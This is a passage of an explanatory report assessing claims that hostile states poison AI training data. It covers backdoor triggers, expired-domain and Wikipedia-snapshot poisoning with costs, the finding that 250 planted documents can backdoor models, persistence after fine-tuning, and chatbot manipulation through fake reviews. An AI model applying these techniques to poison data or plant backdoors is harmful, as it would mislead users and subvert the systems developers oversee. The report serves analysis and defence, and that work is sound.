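# Foreign adversaries and the weaknesses of AI data and models: what the threat argument assumes and what the evidence shows

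## What does it mean to exploit a weakness in an AI system's data or model?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, learns from a huge body of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model predicts that text well. The model's answers about a war, a vaccine or a border come largely from this training data, because nobody writes rules for them. Anyone who can alter the data or the parameters therefore has some chance of altering the answers. Governments and security analysts worry that hostile states will try to corrupt the data AI systems learn from, hide behaviour inside models, or exploit slants the models already have.

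Computer scientists study such attacks under the name adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard guide to the field's vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. It covers only attacks that work because the system learned from data, and leaves ordinary hacking, such as breaking into the platform on which a model runs, to conventional cybersecurity.

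### From web crawl to answer

Olmo 3 is a convenient model to study from start to finish because its makers, who work mainly at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released the data and code for every stage of its development along with the model. Most developers disclose far less, even those who offer open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Olmo 3 is small by commercial standards, though, with versions of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

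Developers start building a training dataset by collecting text. The usual source is Common Crawl, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a non-profit snapshot of the web with billions of pages. The Olmo team added scientific papers, computer code and encyclopaedia articles to this source. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put the resulting pool at over 9 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

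Before training a model, developers discard most of the raw text they collect. Ai2's crawler gathered 238 million PDF documents, starting from academic sites. The team kept the English ones, then removed files in which spam or search-engine bait exceeded 0.4% of the words, near-duplicates, documents with sensitive personal information, and files heavy with tables or numbers. These steps, which did not include checking whether a document was true, left 108 million documents.

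For web pages, the team also used a program that rates quality, and the rating determines how often a page appears in the training data. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-rated 40% of the text is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. A propagandist who posts the same article on a thousand sites may gain little, because the duplicate filter removes near-copies, while a single well-written page could be counted several times. Developers can also use filters to enforce rules about content. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on another language model, describes a classifier that screens crawled text for "policy-prohibited data", with the stated aim of meeting safety and ethical guidelines. A government that wanted to keep certain subjects out of a model could press for their removal at this step.

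The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For Olmo 3, it covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The team then trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering, a stage developers call midtraining. This data included reasoning text written by other organisations' models, such as Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. A developer who uses such text relies on the model that produced it.

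The developer next fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset to adjust how it behaves. The Olmo team used sample requests with good responses, then pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. The developer then releases the model, either as a file for download or as a service on its own computers.

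When a user asks a question, many chatbots draw on documents from the web or a database as well as their own parameters. They search for relevant documents, place them next to the question, and write an answer from both. This process, called retrieval, leaves the model unchanged but has a known weakness. Vassilev and colleagues point out that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a retrieved page can contain a command that the model follows.

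Each stage gives different people a way in:

| Stage | Outsider | Supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection and filtering | Publishes or edits pages that a crawler may collect | Provides a dataset with altered entries | Adds documents or weakens a filter |
| Pretraining and midtraining | Has no direct way in | Provides machine-written text with a hidden slant, or tampered software | Changes the data mix or the training code |
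| Fine-tuning | Submits dishonest examples or ratings, where the developer gathers them from the public | Sells dishonest examples or ratings | Rewrites examples or the rules for judging them |
| Release | Republishes an altered copy of an open-weight model | Delivers an altered model to a business that builds on it | Alters the parameters before release |
| Retrieval | Publishes a page that the search is likely to find | Alters the search index or database | Changes which sources the system favours |

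An outsider can most easily exploit the first and last stages, where the system takes in public web pages. Access to the stages in between mostly requires a commercial relationship or a job.

### The attacks and their names

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who wrote to it, and in less than 24 hours they had corrupted it so badly that Microsoft took it down. The attack was easy because Tay updated itself continuously, whereas a model like Olmo 3 learns from a fixed collection that its developer has already filtered. An attacker who can reach the parameters or the training procedure may change those directly instead of the data, which researchers call model poisoning.

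A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, an image pattern or a situation. In early experiments on text, researchers used the meaningless string "cf" as the trigger. The model labelled passages correctly unless they contained "cf", in which case it gave the label the attacker had chosen. In images, a small square of white pixels can serve as the trigger. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

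To use a backdoor of this kind, an attacker has to corrupt the training and later get the trigger into the input. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes other attacks that need only the first step. They take effect on a chosen class of inputs, which could be everything that touches on politics. Ordinary users then set off the behaviour themselves by asking about the subject, so this variant suits propaganda better than sabotage.

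In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to an already trained system so that it makes a mistake. Researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and caused a program to misclassify them. Cruder methods can also work. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service.

Retrieval manipulation means placing material where an AI system will look it up when it answers. The NIST taxonomy covers this under two terms. Indirect prompt injection uses pages that carry hidden instructions, and knowledge base poisoning uses documents that an attacker slips into the database a system searches. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a single crafted document steered a system's answers. The simplest version is to publish a false article on a subject about which little else exists, which takes no technical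 trick. The developer can end the article's effect quickly by blocking the site, without retraining anything.

### Two numbers that measure an attack

Experiments on poisoning usually report two fractions:

poisoning rate = poisoned training examples ÷ all training examples

attack success rate = test inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour ÷ all test inputs meant to produce it

Suppose a researcher slips 50 poisoned examples into a set of 100,000, a poisoning rate of 0.05%. She then gives the model 200 prompts that contain the trigger, and 180 of them produce the planted behaviour, so the attack success rate is 90%. She would also test the model on prompts without the trigger, because a model that does worse at everything invites suspicion. When the behaviour is a matter of degree, such as how hostile a summary sounds, Fendley and colleagues score each output from 0 to 1 and take the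 average.

The poisoning rate and the success rate can both mislead. A tiny poisoning rate may still involve many documents, since 0.001% of a billion is 10,000. Whether the rate or the absolute number matters more is a question for experiments on poisoning through the open web. Counting documents can also mislead, because one page that a filter rates highly may enter training seven times. A success rate is informative only when compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model. If the poisoned model makes a false claim in 20% of its answers and an unpoisoned model makes it in 18%, the attack has achieved very little.

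### Errors and slants without an attacker

Training data is often flawed without anyone intending it. In accidental contamination, for instance, test questions leak into the training data, so a model scores well on a test it has in effect already seen. Ettinger and colleagues built a procedure to remove such questions from their midtraining data. Ordinary poor data is even more common: outdated pages, jokes that a model learns as fact, and honest mistakes that one site copies from another. The damage can look the same as the result of poisoning, because the training procedure doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes. But poisoning is intentional, so Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy and other flaws that don't involve an adversary from their taxonomy.

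Three kinds of political slant also need to be distinguished. A planted bias is one an attacker deliberately put into the model. A state-required bias is one a developer builds in because its government's rules demand it. An inherited bias is one the model picked up from its data or training without anyone intending it. Laboratory work shows that planting a bias is possible. In one experiment in the review by Fendley and colleagues, between 100 and 500 politically slanted responses in the fine-tuning data were enough to slant a model, and the slant spread to subjects the examples did not cover.

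A model may always use one country's name for a disputed island because someone seeded the training data with that name, because the law where the developer works requires it, or because most text in the language of the answer uses it. The answer is the same in all three cases, so it alone cannot prove an attack. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the training data, the filtering rules, the instructions to the people who wrote the fine-tuning examples, or the law itself.

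The kinds can also overlap. If a government controls its country's press, a foreign developer's model trained on that press may pick up a slant that the government wanted but never aimed at any AI system. That model's bias is inherited, even though the government benefits from it.

### What counts as evidence

Claims about these threats often slide from "researchers did this" to "states are doing this". Four levels of evidence keep such claims apart.

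An attack is shown in a laboratory when researchers make it work on a model and data they control, as with the string "cf". It is feasible in real pipelines when someone demonstrates that the necessary access exists in practice. For example, some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and change what they serve. An attack counts as attempted by a state when evidence ties a government to it, whether or not it achieved anything. It is effective on a deployed system when it changes the behavior of a product that people use.

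These levels do not have to be reached in order. Tay reached the last one with no state involved, and a government could spend years on a campaign that changes no model. Attribution, the question of who was responsible, therefore has to be investigated separately. The poisoning rate and the attack success rate contain no information about it, so investigators have to look for evidence in money, staff, servers and documents.

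In a hypothetical case, someone asks a chatbot why a dam collapsed, and it falsely answers that engineers from a neighbouring country sabotaged it. A news site with ties to a third government carries the same claim. An investigator would have to know several things before calling this a successful poisoning by that government.

1. Did the chatbot look the claim up? If it searched the web and found the site, the model may be untouched, and "poisoning" is the wrong word. Asking again with the search function off would be a start.

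2. Was the claim in the training data? The site must have published it before the developer stopped collecting, and the page must have survived the filters. Olmo 3's scientific papers, for example, stop at December 2024. Ai2 also offers a tool called OlmoTrace, which, as Ai2 (2025) explained in its December newsletter, shows users which training documents contain text that matches an answer. With most commercial chatbots an outsider cannot check.

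3. Did the page cause the answer? Matching text does not settle it. When an Olmo model wrongly claimed that the software developer Simon Willison had co-founded the AI company Cohere, he found that the documents OlmoTrace returned had nothing to do with him. The cleanest test would be to train the model again without the page, but the training of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. The claim may also have reached the model from other sites, or the model may have made it up.

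4. Did anyone intend to influence AI systems? Propaganda for human readers ends up in web crawls too.

5. What do the site's "ties" to the government amount to? They could mean ownership, funding, direct orders or mere sympathy.

6. How often does it happen? One screenshot records one answer. The investigator would need many differently worded questions, and the same questions put to a model that never met the page.

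What to call this case depends on the findings. If the site's operators wrote the article so that chatbots would find it, and the chatbot did, the case is retrieval manipulation. It is a state operation only if the fifth answer supports that. If the page was in the training data but was written only for human readers, the model picked up an existing falsehood. The screenshot and the website alone do not yet place the case at any of the four levels, because a false answer from a chatbot is not by itself evidence of an attack.

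## What is the national-security argument, and what does it assume?

In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, listed data poisoning in its final report among the ways to attack AI systems, along with evasion and the copying of models. Security agencies in several countries, including China, have since warned about such attacks at greater length. They have written mostly about what an attacker could do, and much less about what any government has done.

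### Warnings from the United States and its allies

The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives a detailed official account in *AI Data Security* (2025), which it wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They wrote it for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

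The agencies' evidence that outsiders could poison training data is mostly about cost. They estimate that spending roughly $1,000 on lapsed domains often gives an attacker enough control of an image dataset to poison it effectively, and that $60 can be enough. They also say that someone who edits Wikipedia just before its twice-monthly snapshot could poison as much as 6.5% of the snapshot. They call both methods "viable threats" to anyone who trains on web-scale data. These figures come from research published in 2023, and the agencies mention no incident or hostile state in their chapters on poisoning. If an attack costs $60, developers have a reason to protect themselves against everybody, but they can't tell from the price whether a government is interested.

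Later statements from the same countries also rest on experiments and hypothetical examples. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran poisoning experiments with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* suggests that such attacks "may be easier than previously believed". In April 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took written testimony on the subject. Staheli (2026), in *Diane Staheli Testimony*, asked the commissioners to imagine an attacker who knows that a developer scrapes public text, and who writes blog posts, forum threads and social media posts that blend in with the rest.

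### Warnings from Beijing

China's Ministry of State Security, which runs the country's intelligence service and secret police, named "data poisoning" as a risk in November 2023, according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. In *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*, Cai summarises the other risks on the ministry's list as data leaks, cyberattacks and effects on the economy and the military.

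The ministry raised the subject again on 5 August 2025, in an article on its WeChat account. According to *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025), a report in the state-run *China Daily*, the ministry wrote that false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints often pollute the sources AI learns from. It also warned of "recursive pollution", in which falsehoods written by one model end up in the training data of the next. In Zou's account, the ministry was warning about bad data from any cause and did not accuse any foreign state.

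The ministry also cited a statistic that harmful outputs rise by 11.2% when 0.01% of the training text is false. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese newspaper, added that they rise by 7.2% when 0.001% of the text is false. Neither newspaper names the research, and the figures are hard to interpret without it. Suppose a model trained without the false text gives harmful answers 10% of the time. A rise "by 11.2%" could mean that the share of harmful answers goes to 11.1%, which few users would notice, or to 21.2%, which would be a serious problem.

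The research may be *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Eric Karl Oermann and colleagues. They simulated an attack on a popular training dataset by replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The percentage of poisoned text matches the ministry's figure, but the link is a guess. If it is right, the ministry generalized a result about medical misinformation.

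Zou also interviewed Zhang Xi, a professor of cybersecurity in Beijing, who warned of campaigns by adversaries to inject content that contradicts China's "core socialist values". His example was foreign models that had produced separatist text about Tibet. That example doesn't show poisoning, because the web has many arguments for Tibetan independence that nobody planted to influence AI systems.

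In 2026 Chinese officials began to connect poisoning with foreign enemies more directly, although the case that became public was commercial. For a consumer-rights broadcast in March, the state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider make up a smartwatch called the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), the insider used software bought on an ordinary shopping site to generate fake specifications, reviews and experts. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several chatbots were recommending it.

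Firms sell this service as generative engine optimisation (GEO), the chatbot equivalent of raising a website's search ranking. A three-month subscription costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), and one provider told CCTV it had served more than 200 clients in a year. Retraining a large model takes longer than an afternoon, so the chatbot almost certainly found the fake reviews by searching. That is retrieval manipulation in this report's terms, though Chinese media call it "AI poisoning".

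On 21 April the ministry issued another warning, which Wang (2026) reported for CCTV in *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* (roughly, "Polluted data, rigged rankings: the AI you trust may already have been poisoned"). After describing the GEO trade, the ministry said that poisoning often serves unfair competition and may even involve espionage, and that hostile anti-China forces abroad may use the same channels to spread political rumours. It also described backdoors that someone could insert while fine-tuning a model or through a plug-in. It named no case in which a foreign government had done either.

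The minister, Chen Yixin, was equally careful in September, when he wrote about six risks from AI. He pointed to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability. But Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen didn't claim anyone had used them against China.

### The argument in full

Few authors have set out the whole argument, from altered data to national harm. Hershkovitz (2026) does so in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv. The Israel National Cyber Directorate and the research arm of Israel's defence ministry supported the project, so the primer comes from the community responsible for anticipating such attacks.

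Shay Hershkovitz starts by comparing data poisoning with hacking and propaganda. A hacker usually has to break into a protected system, and a propagandist has to get people to read or watch something. Someone who poisons data has to do neither, because the victim's own developers collect the material and its analysts read the result in a summary or recommendation, without seeing the page it came from. An analyst who doubts the summary and checks Wikipedia may find the same falsehood there, because the model also learned from Wikipedia.

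Hershkovitz describes an AI system as three layers: data at the bottom, then the algorithms that learn from it, then the applications in which people act on the output. He argues that damage to the data can spread to the layers above. It may also lie dormant until a crisis, so a state could prepare an attack years before it needs one. The defender has to inspect everything, which takes far more resources than the attack does. He concludes that governments should defend public datasets and model repositories and expect some poisoning to succeed.

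### Six assumptions

For a hostile state to do serious harm in this way, six things have to be true.

| Assumption | What has to be true | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The state can put material where a developer or a search tool will collect it | Attempts to buy domains, edit pages or submit data |
| Survival | The material gets through filters and later training | Trials with real filters and full training runs |
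| Control | The system then does what the state wants | Comparison of a poisoned model with a clean one |
| Concealment | Nobody notices in time | Blind trials of detection methods |
| Reliance | Someone acts on the output in a matter of consequence | Studies of how officials, soldiers or voters use AI |
| Preference | The state would rather do this than use easier means | Orders, budgets, contracts, testimony |

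Access, survival, control and concealment are technical assumptions, which researchers can test without knowing anything about foreign governments. Reliance depends on how the target behaves. An army that never uses a chatbot in targeting decisions avoids that particular danger, however well the attack works. Preference concerns the attacking state's conduct, so no experiment on a model can settle it.

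The argument holds only if all six assumptions do, so it is weaker than it may sound. Suppose, for illustration, that each assumption has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8^6, or about 26%. Five attempts at those odds would give attackers a 78% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. But a filter that stops one article will probably stop the next four as well, and a state that prefers other methods won't try at all.

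The published evidence that adversaries can gain access is strong. It includes the prices given by the NSA and its partners, and the work of China's generative engine optimization (GEO) firms, which place material for paying customers every day.

Whether planted material survives filtering gets less attention. Hershkovitz writes that it "may be enough" for an attacker to place material where future systems are likely to ingest it. But ingested material may still be removed before training, as the filtering of Olmo 3's data showed. The agencies concede, however, that filtering out malicious data at web scale is a "best-effort endeavor" for which they cannot yet prescribe a method.

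To control a model, an attacker must be able to choose the result. The Chinese ministry's 11.2% figure would show, at most, that false text makes a model worse in general. A government that wants chatbots to blame its neighbour for a collapsed dam needs a specific answer to a specific question, preferably without other changes that might alert the developer. General damage is easier to cause, so evidence of it doesn't show that an attacker can control a specific answer.

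The sources differ on how easily an attack can be concealed. Hershkovitz writes that studies "repeatedly show" the best detectors doing only slightly better than chance when little of the data is poisoned, but his note cites only one preprint, about AI systems that write computer code. The agencies offer a rule of thumb that a sudden change suggests an attacker, while a slow one is probably data drift, the gradual decline in performance that sets in when the world no longer resembles the training data. That rule would easily miss a patient state of the kind Hershkovitz describes, and it would also miss a backdoor. Concealment is therefore plausible, as the warnings say, but one preprint on code generators is weak evidence for a claim about detectors in general.

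Hershkovitz addresses reliance on AI mainly by listing what poisoning "can" affect, from intelligence assessments to public-health surveillance. The list is reasonable, but the amount of harm depends on how people use the output and whether they check it.

The official warnings hardly discuss the remaining question, which is whether a state would prefer poisoning to other methods. Hershkovitz argues that a state might like poisoning because it is cheap, it is easy to deny, and it doesn't require anyone to believe a propagandist. But a state that poisons pretraining data has to wait for a training run whose date and filters it doesn't know, and it may never learn whether the poisoning worked. For example, a scientific paper planted a month after the Olmo team's cut-off would not have reached the model. A government that wants to sway a vote next month has better tools, including bots, leaks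 and bribes. Retrieval manipulation avoids the wait for a training run, so it is a more likely choice than poisoning pretraining data for anything urgent.

A state that already publishes propaganda for human readers may not have to choose, because any effect on AI systems requires no extra effort. The preference assumption is then easy to meet. Shen Yang, a Tsinghua University professor whom Zou interviewed, thinks that deliberate manipulation of AI occurs but is usually isolated and seldom part of a coordinated conspiracy.

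### Is poisoning "no longer hypothetical"?

Hershkovitz ends his summary by claiming that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". He supports this with four cases, in a chapter that presents them as "real-world" incidents.

The first is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016. Within 16 hours of its launch, Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets and was denying the Holocaust. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and never disclosed the technical weakness. Hershkovitz himself classifies the case as opportunistic manipulation by the public.

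His second case is the research on Wikipedia and on LAION, a collection of image links, that produced the $60 and 6.5% figures. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich did this work to demonstrate what an attacker could do. Hershkovitz says so in the case itself, but his introduction to the chapter describes the work as poisoning "by technically sophisticated adversaries", so someone who read only the introduction would think that these datasets had been attacked. He also gives 6.5% of English Wikipedia as the least an attacker could poison, while the allied agencies give it as the most. On either reading, the work shows that an attack is feasible in real pipelines.

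In the third case, from 2018, Jagielski and colleagues attacked models that predict how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs. Too much can cause fatal bleeding and too little can leave a clot. The models were linear regressions, which are far simpler than language models because they only multiply facts about the patient by learned weights and add up the results. The researchers framed the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the weights that best fit all the training data, clean and poisoned. The attacker's outer problem is to choose the poisoned records that make the resulting model as wrong as possible.

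The attack changed the predicted dose for three quarters of the patients by an average of 93%, which would turn a dose of 5 mg into either 9.7 mg or less than 0.4 mg. But these were records in a research dataset, and Hershkovitz calls the work a "controlled research study", so it belongs at the laboratory level. It is also weak evidence about chatbots, because an attacker can't calculate the ideal poison for a model with billions of parameters in anything like the same way.

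Only the fourth case, the Pravda network, involves a state. The network is a large group of Russian-linked websites that republish pro-Kremlin material and have appeared in Wikipedia's references. Hershkovitz writes in his summary that this material "may later be scraped" into training data or turn up through retrieval, but in the chapter on cases he writes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data". The second claim needs evidence from training data or from a comparison of models, and he reports only that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot gave no warning when asked about the network's content. A missing warning doesn't show what a model learned, just as Zhang's separatist answers don't show who was responsible for them.

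None of the four cases shows a state changing what a deployed system does. Hershkovitz's sentence is still defensible if "vulnerability" has its usual meaning in security, a weakness that someone could exploit, because the weakness is real. At the start of the next part, he makes a stronger claim that his four cases don't support, calling poisoning "an operational threat executed by a diverse ecosystem of actors".

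Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to state-aligned contractors and similar go-betweens. The incidents supposedly targeted public model repositories and "AI middleware", the software that connects models to other systems. This would be direct evidence of states' conduct, but the claim has no visible support. Hershkovitz names neither the incidents nor the contractors, and none of the six works he cites appears, from its title, to investigate an incident. Two present attacks that researchers devised, one of them from 2017. Two are surveys of the technical literature, one is the NIST taxonomy, and one is a law-review article on big data and national security.

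His examples of states working through people they hire have a similar problem. One is NotPetya, destructive malware for which the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers. It had nothing to do with training data. The other is a network of pro-China Wikipedia editors, which he documents with a BBC report from September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The report shows that people will manipulate a source that AI systems draw on, but not that they had AI systems in mind.

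### The case for warning early

The primer's advice is still reasonable, because a warning that waits for a proven attack comes too late to prevent it. Hershkovitz points out that once a model has learned from poisoned data, the influence is hard to separate from the rest of its parameters, and the methods for removing it are immature. Retraining is the sure remedy, but for the larger version of Olmo 3 it would cost millions of dollars, much more than checking the data beforehand.

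Precaution doesn't require the threat to be likely, either. A safeguard is worth buying when

cost of the safeguard < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

A safeguard that costs $50,000 and protects against a $100 million loss would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that loss by more than 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can measure the chance of a state poisoning a model that precisely, but a cheap enough safeguard can be justified without a precise estimate.

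Several measures that the NSA and its partners recommend are of this kind. The maker of a dataset can publish a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, so that anyone who downloads the file later can check that it is still the same. This check detects files altered by the buyer of a lapsed domain, whether the buyer is a foreign government or an ordinary scammer. Hershkovitz's proposal to rehearse how analysts behave when an AI system gives plausible but unreliable answers would be useful even if no state ever poisoned anything, because such systems make mistakes on their own.

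Other measures are more disruptive and need better evidence. The agencies advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it for now, which would rule out the main source of text for most language models. Banning another country's models would be more disruptive still, and the case for a ban would depend on claims about that country's conduct.

Governments can also use the threat for their own purposes. In May 2026 China's internet regulator added data poisoning to the targets of a four-month campaign against AI abuses, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). Such poisoning does harm consumers, but China Media Project sees the campaign against "AI poisoning" as part of an older pattern, in which the Communist Party describes a new technology as contaminated and presents itself as the only cure.

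## Could an outsider poison a model through the open web?

An outsider who wants to poison a model has to go through the public web, so experiments on this route test the assumptions of access, survival and control. Researchers have shown that access can be cheap. The evidence on survival and control is less complete, because most experiments test one step and assume the others, and no leading experiment has tracked a planted page into a commercial model.

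### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker had already altered the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an attacker could do that. They examined ten popular image datasets. Such datasets usually contain web addresses and captions but not the pictures themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can therefore replace its pictures for everyone who downloads them later.

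For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000 in the case of the dataset LAION-400M. COYO-700M was exposed even when it was new. It took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that would have cost less than $1,000 in total.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a picture they had chosen in 60% of cases.

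Their second attack exploits the timing of Wikipedia's twice-monthly snapshots. The snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given page. About a third of the bad edits that volunteers eventually undo stay up for more than an hour. An edit made shortly before the copy therefore has a fair chance of entering the snapshot, where it remains even after the live page is corrected.

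Carlini and colleagues combined the prediction error with the speed of corrections to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, the figure security agencies now quote. They call it conservative because it allows only one attempt per article, but they expect that limits on rapid editing and bans on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker below it. Of the 35 other languages they studied, 22 were easier to poison than English, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves and estimated all these figures from the edit history.

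They also checked whether somebody had already used the first attack by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In a dataset of 3.3 million images they found one such domain, whose new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a search of LAION-400M. These checks covered two image datasets up to 2022 and 2023, so they provide little evidence about text or later years.

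After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets published a hash of each image, and the researchers added a matching check to the most popular download tool. Three datasets that appeared later came without hashes. One reason may be that the check also rejects harmless images, because website owners often resize and re-save them. In the 3.3-million-image dataset, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would therefore discard more than 60% of the available images to exclude a few bad ones. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include later corrections, which would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the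 snapshots.

### How many documents does it take?

Neither attack reaches the bulk of a language model's data, which comes from ordinary web pages. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the data, often put at 0.1%. For a model like Olmo 3, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data, that share would be 5.9 billion tokens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments behind AISI's warning and argues that the share of poisoned data is the wrong measure. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers aimed to produce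 a model that wrote normally until it met the trigger and then produced gibberish.

The larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, a level at which the text was visibly incoherent.

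The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The share fell by a factor of more than 20 with little change in the effect. The team saw the same pattern when they trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model further so that a trigger made it switch from English to German.

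The number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data because clean text weakens a learned response mainly when it trains the model to respond differently. If the trigger is a string that nobody else uses, another billion clean pages contain nothing that would train the model out of the response. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may cancel out any dilution that does occur.

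The same reasoning suggests caution about claims that a state could spread propaganda this way. A state that wants chatbots to blame its neighbour for a war has to compete with everything else written about that war, and the amount of competing text grows with the dataset. A lasting political slant also has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, without a trigger. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy because any nonsense will do, but users notice it at once. A saboteur would need the model to produce something specific and plausible at the right moment.

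*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that although the result makes poisoning more plausible, it doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading commercial model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also report that the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, and they didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning.

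Later work on scaling has not settled whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments with gibberish and language switching in four model sizes, but they vary the poisoned share of tokens and measure the models on clean text, which tests for general damage rather than backdoors.

### What survives later training

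Zhang, Rando and colleagues did include fine-tuning in an earlier experiment, described in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models into chatbots on clean data. They tested whether attacks with four different aims survived this step, a property Fendley and colleagues call persistence.

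The backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived fine-tuning best, and some of the poisoned models still answered with nonsense every time the trigger appeared. A second backdoor also persisted. It made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's private instructions. A third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but fine-tuning overwrote it. The trigger still often made those models produce incoherent text, but by the researchers' measure they were no less safe than unpoisoned models.

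The fourth aim comes closest to propaganda. The researchers chose 50 product comparisons, such as whether HP or Epson makes more reliable printers, and 50 factual ones. They planted dialogues that always favoured one side and used no trigger. After fine-tuning, the models consistently leaned towards the planted answers, and the largest one generated the claim that California is bigger than Texas.

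This is good evidence that pretraining can plant a simple false belief, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The poison was 100 million tokens of chat transcripts, which a filter could easily recognise. The researchers measured success by which of two opposite sentences the model assigned a higher probability, a much narrower test than whether it would argue for a political position. They tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack, whose effect persisted down to 0.001%.

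Zhang and colleagues think an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for an early Olmo model, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.27% of the total. The attacker would have to edit roughly one article in fifteen within about a day, without Wikipedia blocking the accounts.

### Comments on ordinary websites

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines poisoning through Common Crawl, which supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067%. The hypothetical attacker owns no websites and doesn't know which pages a developer will use, so they post thousands of comments under other people's articles, as spammers already do.

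To avoid harming real sites, the researchers posted nothing on them. They worked with saved pages from Common Crawl and estimated how likely a planted comment was to reach the training data:

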